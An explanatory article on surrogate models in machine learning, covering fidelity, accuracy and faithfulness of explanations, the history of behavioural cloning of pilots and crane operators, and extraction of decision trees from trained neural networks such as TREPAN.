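# Explaining a predictive model through a separate surrogate model

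## What does it mean to explain one model with another?

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one, so that people can understand the complicated model by studying the simple one. The complicated model, called the predictor, produces the answers that people act on. It may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers or a combination of hundreds of smaller models, and even the engineers who built it usually cannot tell from its contents why a given input led to a given answer. The surrogate is used only to explain the predictor. It reproduces the predictor's answers as closely as it can in a form that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules.

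Suppose a bank uses a neural network to grant or refuse loans based on details of the application, such as income, debts and years in the present job. A loan officer who looks inside the network for the reason behind a refusal finds only numerical weights. To explain the network's decisions, an analyst feeds it a few thousand applications, each of which is called a query, and records its answers. The analyst then gives the applications and answers to a standard program for learning decision trees, treating the network's answers as if they were the truth. The resulting tree might read: refuse if debts exceed 40% of income; otherwise refuse if the applicant has been in the job for less than a year and wants more than £10,000; otherwise grant. The loan officer can check any application against it in seconds. However, the program learned the tree only from the network's answers, without any record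 of which applicants repaid or defaulted.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual condition for reading the tree in the network's place, which is that the two models' answers must be highly similar. Similarity has a price, because a closer imitation tends to need a bigger tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the trade as a minimisation. From some class of readable models, choose the model g that makes

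L(g, h) + λR(g)

as small as possible. Here h is the predictor, L measures how far g's answers depart from h's, and R measures how complicated g is. The number λ sets how much imitation the analyst will give up for simplicity. With λ at zero the analyst gets the closest copy the class allows, which may be a tree that nobody could read.

Terms for both models vary. Vidal and Ferry call the predictor the teacher, and much of the literature calls it a black box. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, lists "proxy", "interpretative" and "approximate" models as other names for surrogates. Páez also points out that some surrogates explain nothing to a lay reader. For example, engineers may compress a large network into a smaller one that is just as opaque.

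### Symbols, weights and trees

The tree in the example is a symbolic model, and the network is a sub-symbolic one. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2025), a survey of 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from opaque predictors, adopts an older test for the difference. A symbolic representation has a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them in possibly endless ways, and a meaning for each symbol and each combination the grammar allows. The rule "If debts exceed 40% of income, refuse" passes this test because anyone can take it apart and say what each piece means, or add another condition and still have a rule.

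A neural network fails the test. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result to other units. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs fit the examples. What the network learns about debt may be spread across thousands of weights, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

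In a decision tree, each internal node tests one attribute of the case, each branch corresponds to a result of the test, and each leaf holds an answer. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that every path from the root to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule, so a tree is also a set of rules. The learning program builds the tree by repeatedly splitting the cases, looking for splits that leave each group with one predominant answer while keeping the number of groups low.

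A symbolic model can still be hard to read. A decision tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, but one ten questions deep can have 1,024, each at the end of a ten-part condition. According to Páez, only studies with users can determine when a tree is no longer simple enough to help.

The analyst can keep the surrogate small by limiting the cases it covers. The analyst's tree is a global surrogate, which approximates the network's behaviour on all applications. A local surrogate does so only for cases close to a particular one. To explain one applicant's refusal, the analyst could make many slightly altered copies of that application, run the network on each, and fit a simple formula to the outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates why this is easier. The boundary between a predictor's "yes" and "no" regions may wind too much for any straight line to follow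 all of it, but a short stretch can be nearly straight. The formula fitted for one applicant may be quite wrong for another.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Two easily confused percentages describe how good a surrogate is. Accuracy is how often a model's answers match the truth, and fidelity is how often the surrogate's answers match the predictor's. Guidotti and colleagues observe that both are calculated the same way, except that fidelity uses the predictor's answers in place of the real ones.

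Suppose the analyst tests both models on 100 past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. Each model sorts every loan into one of two classes, "will repay" or "will default". The network gets 90 right. The tree agrees with the network on 85 of those 90 and on 7 of the 10 that the network gets wrong.

| | Tree agrees with network | Tree disagrees with network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85 (tree right) | 5 (tree wrong) | 90 |
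| Network wrong | 7 (tree wrong) | 3 (tree right) | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Fidelity counts every loan on which the tree and the network agree, whether or not they are correct, which gives 85 + 7 = 92, or 92%. The tree's accuracy counts the loans on which the tree matches what the borrower did. These are the 85 where it agrees with a correct prediction from the network and the 3 where it disagrees with a wrong one, which gives 88, or 88%. The 3 count as correct because there are only two classes, though with three or more, the tree could disagree with a wrong prediction and still be wrong.

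The 7 mistakes that the tree shares with the network raise its fidelity but lower its accuracy. A bank that wants to find out where its network goes wrong needs a surrogate that makes the same mistakes. The 3 loans that only the tree gets right therefore count as errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

Neither fidelity nor accuracy determines the other. A tree with 92% fidelity to this network differs from it on 8 loans. The tree's accuracy would have been 82% if the network had been right on all 8, and 98% if it had been wrong on all 8. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The toy example in *Understanding surrogate explanations* measures agreement over an even grid of points spanning the range of the data, and the same surrogate could well score differently on the mix of people who actually apply for loans. *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses "accuracy"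 and "fidelity" interchangeably for agreement with the black box, so readers of this literature have to check what a surrogate's answers were compared with when a percentage is given without explanation.

### Faithfulness

A surrogate can give the same answers as the predictor without reaching them in the same way. Whether it reaches them in the same way is a question of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

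Suppose the loan network's answers depend only on income and debts, and that older applicants at this bank mostly earn more and owe less. A tree that splits on age could then match a large share of the network's answers, even though the network doesn't use age. A young applicant who read the tree would wrongly conclude that youth was the obstacle and that a pay rise would not help.

People who use fidelity to test faithfulness rely on an assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is fairly safe to assume that the same process gives the same predictions, so a disagreement between the tree and the network is evidence that they reason differently. The converse is doubtful, since many different calculations can produce the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*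 (2025) therefore distinguishes "behavioural faithfulness", which means matching outputs, from "explanatory faithfulness", which means a step-by-step match with the model's internal mechanisms. Other work uses the term more loosely. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" when its outputs equal the predictor's on every input in the domain of interest, which is perfect fidelity, though the surrogate may still compute those outputs differently.

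Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than fidelity, because nobody can tabulate a reasoning process the way the analyst tabulated 100 loans. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions. These proxies can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes measures that rank the same two explanations of an output in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation that simplifies loses something.

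### The model and the world

Even a perfectly faithful surrogate would explain only the network, not lending itself. When the tree refuses people who have been in their job for less than a year, that rule describes how the network answers, and the network may be wrong about whether such people default more often. On the 7 loans where the tree and the network made the same mistake, the tree matches the network's answer but not what the borrower did. Páez calls surrogates "models of models" for this reason. A simplified model in physics or ecology represents a part of the world, while a surrogate represents another model.

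Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two aims "model audit" and "scientific inference", and criticize research on interpretable machine learning for often conflating them. In their running example, an imaginary researcher uses real records from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. A simple linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale of 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. Both numbers have a meaning outside the model. The first is the expected mathematics grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and the second is the strength of the association. The researcher then trains a neural network on all the available attributes of the pupils, and the mean squared error (the average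 of the squared prediction errors) on new data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain may come from the extra attributes. But the network's weights don't correspond to anything about pupils or schools, so inspecting them would teach the researcher nothing about education.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers can learn about the world from the behaviour of an opaque model as a whole, given suitable methods and an estimate of the uncertainty. Without further assumptions, they argue, researchers can learn only about associations, not causes. A surrogate built to imitate a predictor does not on its own justify conclusions about the world. The bank would need evidence that the network is right about borrowers before treating the tree as a finding about them.

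### Other ways to get an explanation

Instead of building a surrogate, a bank that wants explanations could use an inherently interpretable model, a predictor simple enough to serve as its own explanation. This might well be another decision tree of the same size, produced by the same program. But this tree would learn from repayment records instead of another model's predictions, and it would make the decisions itself, so there would be no second model for it to misrepresent. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs to be verified like any other. Researchers had credited attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some input words above others, with this kind of transparency, but later work cast doubt on it.

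Another approach is to keep the network and inspect its internals, tracing which units respond to what and how they affect the output. This addresses faithfulness directly, because it studies the predictor's own mechanism. It also requires access to the weights, which a bank that buys its scores from an outside company may not have, whereas queries alone can be enough to train a surrogate. The units may also be hard to interpret. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a case in which a single unit of an image network responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars and bees.

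Some predictors can also produce their own explanations. A language model can give an answer and then an account of its reasons, whereas a loan-scoring network outputs only a score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that such accounts, from 18 language models, helped other models predict how the model that gave them would answer similar cases, though a minority of the accounts were badly misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of these accounts, which is that the model generates them by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to how it produced that answer.

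Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate is a good choice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in fields such as criminal justice and medicine, people should replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, because a separate explanation must differ somewhere from the model it explains. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists have always learned from simplified, partly false models, and that such an explanation can be just as useful once its limits have been tested.

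## What did behavioural cloning show about turning skill into rules?

In the 1990s, researchers also built surrogate models of skilled people, who can perform a task but cannot fully explain how they do it. Some operators of dockside container cranes, for example, work much better than their colleagues and better than automatic systems, but cannot explain how. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls such skills sub-cognitive because people use them without conscious thought. A fighter pilot has to correct the aircraft faster than anyone can reason about it, so an interview afterwards recovers only part of what the pilot did.

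The British AI researcher Donald Michie and several colleagues worked from skilled people's actions rather than their descriptions of what they did. In behavioural cloning, a computer records the state of the system and the operator's actions throughout a performance. A learning program infers rules from this record that give an action for each state, and researchers test the rules by letting them control the system. The operator plays the role of the predictive model, and the set of rules, called the clone, is the surrogate.

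In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko distinguishes two goals of behavioural cloning. One is an automatic controller that performs the task reliably. The other is a transparent clone that makes the operator's skill explicit, so that engineers can modify it or novices can learn it. The bank's tree in the previous section only had to explain the network's decisions, because the network went on making them. A clone was supposed to both perform the task and explain the skill, and the most instructive experiments were those in which it did only one.

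### From balancing a pole to flying a plane

The simplest test was pole balancing. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged to its top, and the operator keeps the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state of the system consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Sammut credits Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie with the first demonstration of behavioural cloning on this task, in 1990. The idea is older, and Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, credit the first rule-based version to Michie and R. A. Chambers in 1969.

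In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) studied the much harder task of flying a plane in a simulator. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times. It had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left back towards the runway, line up, descend, and land. The simulator was modified to log every change a pilot made to the controls, along with 15 readings such as altitude, airspeed and the angle of the nose. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, for a total of about 90,000.

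The logs needed a lot of preparation before any program could learn from them. A pilot reacts to what was happening a second or more ago, and often acts in anticipation of what is about to happen. The simulator therefore paired each action with the state at an earlier moment. The delay was a guess because, as Sammut admits, there is no way to know what the pilot was responding to. Another program discarded the intermediate values recorded as the stick moved to a new position, which would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest of the data.

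Sammut and colleagues also kept the three pilots' records apart, because rules learned from different pilots would mix their styles. One pilot may hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle and another by adjusting the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down. Michie reports in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* that in all four tasks researchers had cloned by then, the best clones came from a single person's records.

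C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, then built 28 trees per pilot, four for each stage: one each for the elevators, the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. The researchers hand-wrote the code that recognised the end of one stage and switched to the trees for the next. They delayed the trees' outputs by the lag they had assumed for the pilot, and averaged successive outputs so that the controls moved smoothly.

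To make the trees readable, the researchers pruned them by cutting off branches near the leaves. They pruned lightly at first, tried the result in the simulator, and pruned harder until the tree could no longer control the plane. They kept the smallest tree that still flew the plane properly. A tree could pass this test while disagreeing with the pilot at many points.

One pilot's take-off rule for the elevators was very short. It pulled the stick back hard if the plane was moving and the nose was no more than 4° above the horizon, and otherwise kept the stick level. The rule is easy to follow, but a reader who knew only the rule would expect the plane to climb at 4°. The nose usually reached 11°, close to the pilot's own figure, because of the built-in delay.

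For the left turn, Sammut prints two trees that work together. The tree for the rollers banks the plane to the left until the wings tilt by more than 8°, and stops banking left once the compass heading passes 114°. The tree for the elevators pulls the stick back gently when the tilt exceeds 2° and more sharply when it exceeds 10°. Neither tree refers to the other, but the tilt from the rollers triggers the elevators, which produces a coordinated turn. The rules that C4.5 had induced for this turn were quite complex, and Sammut greatly simplified them by what the review calls over-pruning, so the printed trees are a simplified version of a clone that already simplified the pilot's behaviour.

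The working rules were far from anything a person could read. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) measured the original rules for the approach to landing at 8,542 lines of C code, more than the 8,428 examples the program had learned them from. They note that counting lines of C exaggerates the complexity of the trees, but by a factor of less than two. In *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut described these early autopilots as able to complete a flight but neither understandable nor very robust.

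### The clean-up effect

Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko applied behavioural cloning to crane operators in 1994. A crane operator moves a trolley along a beam while raising or lowering a load that swings on a rope, and has to stop the swing before setting the load down. Beginners slow down and wait for the swing to die away. Experts slow the trolley so that the load overtakes it, then speed up and catch the load just above the target. Six volunteers learned on a picture of the crane, while six others saw only instruments showing six numbers and did not know that they were driving a crane. The two groups did equally well. Sammut takes this as a sign that the skill does not depend on conscious reasoning about a physical model. For the clones, Urbančič and Bratko used regression trees, whose leaves hold numbers or formulas rather than classes. These worked without dividing the task into stages.

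In the crane task, as in the flying and cart-and-pole tasks, some clones did better than the people they were copied from, which researchers named the clean-up effect. According to Sammut, pilots' logs contain many spurious actions, caused by inconsistency or by lapses of attention that the pilot then had to correct, and pruning removes them. Michie quotes a similar argument from his 1969 paper with Chambers. Their program divided the possible states of the cart and pole into boxes, counted a person's decisions in each box, and afterwards always applied the more common decision there, so that the person's errors were "averaged out". *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) describes autopilots that flew a simulated F-16 fighter under tighter control than the person who supplied the records. Bratko more cautiously calls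 the effect occasional, though researchers had seen it in every task they tried.

The clean-up effect is useful for building a good autopilot, but it may mislead someone who wants to understand the pilot. The clone improves on the pilot only by acting differently, just as the bank's tree could correct the network only by disagreeing with it. Pruning also cannot distinguish a slip from a rare but deliberate action.

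Michie gives a case in which the clean-up did harm. In one version of pole balancing, players scored mainly by driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. An expert stayed close to the middle, and small errors and corrections in balancing the pole kept carrying the cart across it. The clone had no information about the game's goal. It also stayed close to the middle, but it balanced the pole so accurately that the cart seldom crossed, so it scored badly.

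In practice, the clones were also brittle, failing when the starting conditions changed or something disturbed the system. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of how to recover from being off course. Sammut reports that D. Arentz got sturdier clones in 1994 by adding random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulator while the pilot was flying. According to Suc and Bratko, typically well below half of the induced controllers succeeded. They add that on the crane, the most useful records for regression trees came from slow, cautious operators. The fast operators had the skill most worth copying, but their strategies were harder to clone.

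### A controller that worked but explained little

Bratko's pole-balancing experiment shows most clearly that performance and insight do not always go together. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw four bars on a screen, labelled A, B, C and D, and could push only one way or the other. Each attempt started with the cart two metres from the centre, and the student had to bring it to the middle and hold it there for two seconds. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed to make this easier, and each student had 150 attempts.

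Bratko then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write down their skill as a short Pascal program that would calculate the push from A, B, C and D. Over about a week, they wrote many versions, typically about 30 lines long. None could do the task. The best one brought the cart to the centre but then dropped the pole while trying to slow the cart.

Yet a working program takes only one line. Standard control theory gives a weighted sum of the four numbers, and the controller pushes right or left depending on the sign of the sum. The students blamed their failure partly on reflexes they were probably not aware of. They also noted that the program could use only the current readings, whereas they had paid attention to how long a reading had been moving in the same direction.

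One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later cloned his own skill with a learning program called RETIS. By then he knew what the system was and could watch an animated picture of it. He recorded two careful demonstrations, starting from opposite ends of the track, and used the first ten seconds of each. With heavy pruning, RETIS produced several working controllers, most of them much shorter than his handwritten programs. The one Bratko prints has three leaves. The cart's position determines which leaf applies, and each leaf holds a formula that combines the four numbers into a force.

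The clone did not balance the pole the way Zalar did. It is small, symbolic and successful, so it looks like a good surrogate by the standards of the previous section, but its movements looked more like those of the textbook's one-line controller than like his. He typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps before changing, while the clone changed direction at almost every opportunity, about five times as often. The formulas are also unlikely to describe what he was doing, because nobody works out a weighted sum of four quantities while balancing a pole, and some of the quantities, such as how fast the pole is turning, are hard to judge by eye.

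Bratko concluded that the learning program had been describing the skill in the wrong terms. Crane operators' descriptions of their skill were useless as programs, but they suggested that the operators noticed whether something was increasing or decreasing, had just passed a peak, or was about to cross zero. Bratko therefore replaced each number in Zalar's records with its sign (positive, zero or negative), added the direction of the previous push as a simple form of memory, and dropped the time points at which none of these had changed. That reduced 999 time points to about 400, from which another program learned a decision tree.

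The resulting tree amounts to a short strategy. Someone who is pushing left keeps pushing left if the pole is turning left. If the pole leans left but is coming back up, they keep pushing left until it is upright or nearly so. The same applies with left and right exchanged. Part of this strategy held almost without exception in the data. The next push was to the left in all 85 examples where the previous push was to the left and the pole was turning left or not turning. In the mirror-image case, the next push was to the right in 105 of 106 examples. The other leaves were less decisive, and one had 62 pushes to the left and 35 to the right.

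Unlike the formulas, this tree could not do the task. It did not specify exactly when to change direction, and pruning had removed the cart's position and speed as too irregular, even though the goal was to bring the cart to the centre. Bratko filled these gaps by experimenting with the simulator. If the push changes at different angles on the two sides, the pole swings unevenly and the cart drifts, so an operator can steer the cart by adjusting when the push changes. Bratko set this timing by comparing the clone's movements with Zalar's, and added a few simple rules for when to drift left or right. The resulting controller was far from optimal, but its movements closely resembled Zalar's, and it coped with changes in the starting position, the cart and the pole.

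Bratko thinks the result is probably a correct reconstruction of Zalar's skill. The evidence is only suggestive, since it concerns one operator and part of the resemblance comes from Bratko adjusting the controller to behave like him. Bratko also expected that a novice could use the strategy to learn quickly to balance the pole, but did not report testing this. Michie had already proposed that the most demanding test of machine learning is whether people perform better after studying what the machine has learned.

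The regression tree is the stronger evidence, because it shows that a clone can succeed at a task without doing it the way the person did. Zalar's clone balanced the pole and was short enough to read, but a reader would still have misunderstood how Zalar did it. The difference showed only when Bratko compared the two performances over time, and a count of successful runs would have missed it.

### Learning goals separately from actions

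A pilot who is too low knows that the plane has to climb, and can make it climb by opening the throttle or raising the nose. The early clones mapped instrument readings directly to control movements, with no representation of such goals. Sammut blames this for their brittleness and for rules that did not match human intuition. Several groups therefore tried to learn the operator's goals separately from how to achieve them.

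CHURPS (Compressed Heuristic Universal Reaction Planners), which D. Stirling developed in a 1995 doctoral thesis, required more from the expert than the other versions did. The expert rated how directly each control affects each goal on a scale from 0 to 1. A planning program used the ratings to choose a control for every combination of small and large deviations from the goals, including cases in which some controls had failed. C4.5 then compressed these plans into trees. The method flew the same simulated aircraft more smoothly and robustly than the clones had.

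Stirling had to state the goals much more exactly than the clone's designers had. For the left turn, they had specified little more than where it should begin and end. Stirling added a bank of 25°, give or take 2°, and limits on pitch, airspeed and rate of climb. Sammut points out that a skilled operator does not normally plan this way before acting. The trees describe how someone could fly the plane, given an expert's beliefs about its controls, and only indirectly how the expert flies it.

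Bain and Sammut tried to recover both parts from recordings. Their method, GRAIL, learns one set of rules for the effects of the controls, such as how fast the nose rises at a given elevator setting, and another for the pilot's goals. The goal rules for take-off are roughly to hold the nose high until the plane reaches about 1,900 feet, lower it over the next 80 feet, and nearly level it after that. At each moment the controller finds the current goal and selects the control setting whose effect comes closest to it. The take-off rules shrank from 221 lines to 65, and GRAIL needed one recorded flight for them instead of 30. The rules for the landing approach shrank from 8,542 lines to 680, but the new clone could not yet land the plane, as the old one could.

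Breaking the problem up also helped with skills that don't depend on fast reactions. Michie describes work by Alen Shapiro on a chess ending in which a king and a pawn about to become a queen face a king and a rook. A program could learn a single tree of 83 nodes that classified the ending's 209,718 positions as won or not won, but Michie considered this tree useless to people. Shapiro then had a chess master name eight intermediate ideas, such as whether the pawn's queening is delayed, and the computer learned a small tree for each. The top-level rule had only five conditions. The master supplied the terms, and the program learned how to apply and combine them, which the master could not explain.

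Bratko and Dorian Šuc took the separation further with what they called indirect controllers. Rather than learn an action for each state, the program learns a trajectory, the path that the operator seems to be trying to follow, and a model of how the system responds to the controls. It then chooses

action = argmin over A of diff(model(state, A), trajectory).

It tries each possible action A in the model and takes the one whose predicted result is closest to the trajectory. Only the trajectory is meant to explain the operator.

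Suc and Bratko applied this to the fastest of the crane operators, the kind whose records had defeated regression trees. The program found a formula for the speed at which the trolley should move:

speed = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050Φ

Here X is the position of the trolley, which starts at 0 and has to reach 60, and Φ is the angle of the rope. The resulting controller finished faster than the operator had. Suc and Bratko then dropped the numbers and kept only the direction of each relationship. The trolley should speed up until it is a little under halfway, then slow down. Throughout, it should go faster as the rope angle increases and slower as it decreases, which damps the swing. They filled in this outline with randomly generated functions and found that the exact choice was not crucial to success. This is good evidence that the outline explains why the strategy works, but weaker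 evidence that the operator was using it, since many different controllers fit the same outline.

The same approach produced the most readable flying rules. Šuc and colleagues had pilots fly a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and then land. From some of the recordings, their program learned a two-line steering strategy. The further left the next window lies, the more the plane should bank left, and the higher the window lies, the more the nose should rise, with the opposite for windows to the right or below. Regression trees for the same two quantities sometimes needed up to 20 nodes and controlled the plane less well. The recordings of a more experienced pilot gave a slightly different rule, in which the angle of the nose also depends on the flaps, because this pilot used the flaps and the beginner did not. An instructor can therefore learn about the pilots as well as the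 aircraft from clones that pick up such differences.

Other repairs had similar benefits. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, reused manoeuvres learned in this way on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. Camacho and Brazdil, in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, based their clones on continual correction and compared several ways of writing the rules. Here too, robustness and simplicity conflicted to some extent, since the most robust controllers came from one learning program and the simplest from another.

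### How a pilot differs from a network

These results carry over only partly to surrogates for neural networks. The bank's analyst can run the network on any application, real or invented, as often as needed, and an ordinary scoring network gives the same answer each time. Researchers studying a pilot see responses only to the situations the pilot flies into. Testing a new situation takes another flight, and the pilot may react differently when a situation is repeated. Some of the early clones' brittleness therefore came from the kind of gaps in the data that an analyst could fill by querying the network more.

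The analyst also knows exactly which inputs the network received, whereas nobody knew which instruments a pilot had been looking at, how long ago, or what the pilot remembered from earlier in the flight. Bratko's first clone went wrong partly because it lacked information that Zalar had been using. But people can describe some of what they do, and Bratko chose the vocabulary for the second clone from operators' descriptions. An analyst can't get such hints from the weights of a loan network.

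Parvaz, a system that Bain and Sammut describe, came closer to querying a person. Its autopilot flies until it leaves the intended path. The trainer then either writes a new rule, with help from the program, or takes over the controls and demonstrates. The new information therefore comes from the places where the clone is wrong. The people who tried Parvaz could write rules for most of the flight themselves, but some found it easier to demonstrate the hardest parts, especially the landing.

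The meaning of "behavioural cloning" has since changed. UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning*, a page about the Sydney group's research, defines it as a method that outputs a set of rules, and suggests using it to train airline pilots. More recently, in *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, Guevarra, Das and colleagues (2024) cloned flight instructors and used the clone's decisions to detect students' mistakes in straight and level flight. But the term now usually means training a neural network to reproduce demonstrated actions, and such a network contains no readable rules. It is as opaque as the pilot's own skill, though researchers who want rules can at least query it as often as they like.

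## How are trees and formulas extracted from a trained network?

An analyst who wants rules from a trained network can query it any number of times and inspect all its weights. The researchers who cloned pilots had neither advantage. Decompositional methods use the weights and the hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs, as the bank's analyst did. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) dates the standard classification of these methods to 1995.

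### Reading rules off the weights

The doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) works through the simplest case, a single unit with five yes-or-no inputs. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit outputs "yes" when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false, the total is at least 10 whatever the other inputs are, so the rule "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes" has no exceptions. None of its conditions can be dropped. Without the one on input 5, for example, the total could fall to 6. Two more rules, "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3", complete an exact description of the unit.

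Finding such rules requires a search. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's output. This eliminates one of the three options for each input and leaves 2ⁿ possible rules, or about a million for 20 inputs.

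Most networks have hidden layers, so a decompositional method usually finds rules for each unit and then chains them together. It has to treat every hidden unit as either on or off, although units in trained networks often take values in between. Craven adds that a single hidden unit may not stand for anything a person would recognise, and that the number of rules grows with the size of the network, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Some researchers avoided these problems by changing how they trained the network. One method from 1994 pushed the weights towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit translated directly into a rule. Craven objects that this sidesteps the problem of explaining ordinary networks, since specially trained ones may not learn a task as well.

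Researchers can also use the weights to prove a proposed rule. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun fixes the inputs that the rule mentions, lets the others take any allowed value, and calculates the range of values each unit could have. If the output stays on the "yes" side across its whole range, the rule holds for every input, which no number of queries could establish for a network with continuous inputs. However, the calculation treats the hidden units in a layer as if they varied independently, so it can fail to confirm a true rule. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) also counts a rule as true only if it holds for every input, and studies how hard such rules are to check.

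Later decompositional methods handle networks with many layers. According to *Bern2Edge* (2026), DeepRED extracts rules layer by layer and uses decision trees to describe the hidden units, and ECLAIRE makes this process more scalable. But *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) says that such methods typically work only on very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

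In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided the search through the weights by treating extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the network's outputs as the labels. Their program, TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), works on any predictor that can be queried.

TREPAN first runs the network on all the training examples and replaces the true answers with the network's. It then grows a decision tree from these examples, much as C4.5 would, but considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. If too few training examples reach a node, it makes up more and queries the network about them. The made-up cases have to satisfy the tests higher up the tree. If a node in the bank's tree covers applicants whose debts are at most 40% of income and who have been in their job for less than a year, TREPAN makes up only such applicants. It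 draws each attribute's value at random within these limits, according to how often the value occurs in the training data.

TREPAN uses m-of-n tests, which are more flexible than C4.5's tests. A case passes an m-of-n test if it meets at least m of the n listed conditions. A bank might ask whether at least two of these apply to an applicant: debts above 40% of income, less than a year in the job, and a loan of more than £10,000. An ordinary tree would need several nodes to express this. To build a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's "yes" cases from its "no" cases. It then tries adding conditions, with or without raising m, as long as the separation improves.

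Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next, but TREPAN always expands the node with the most to gain. It scores each node n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 30% of cases reach node A, where fidelity is 80%, and 10% reach node B, where fidelity is 50%. Node A scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and node B scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. TREPAN expands A first, even though the tree is worse at B, because the disagreements at A make up 6% of all cases and those at B only 5%.

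A node stays a leaf if there is more than a 95% chance that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases there. The tree also stops growing when it has 15 tests, the number in a full tree four tests deep.

### What the extracted trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins) among 468 sequences, recognising protein-coding regions among 20,000 DNA sequences, and identifying the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner that also uses m-of-n tests, directly on the data. All the percentages come from cases held back from training.

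| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
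| Tests in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than both kinds of tree learned from the data. The advantage over the other trees was statistically significant on every task except promoters. On heart disease, ID2-of-3 beat C4.5 by only 3.6 points, while TREPAN beat it by 10.8, so m-of-n tests probably account for only a small part of the improvement.

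TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests, but each test could contain several conditions. Its protein-coding tree had 36 conditions, compared with 155 in C4.5's, but its promoter tree had more than C4.5's, with 23.8 compared with 11.2.

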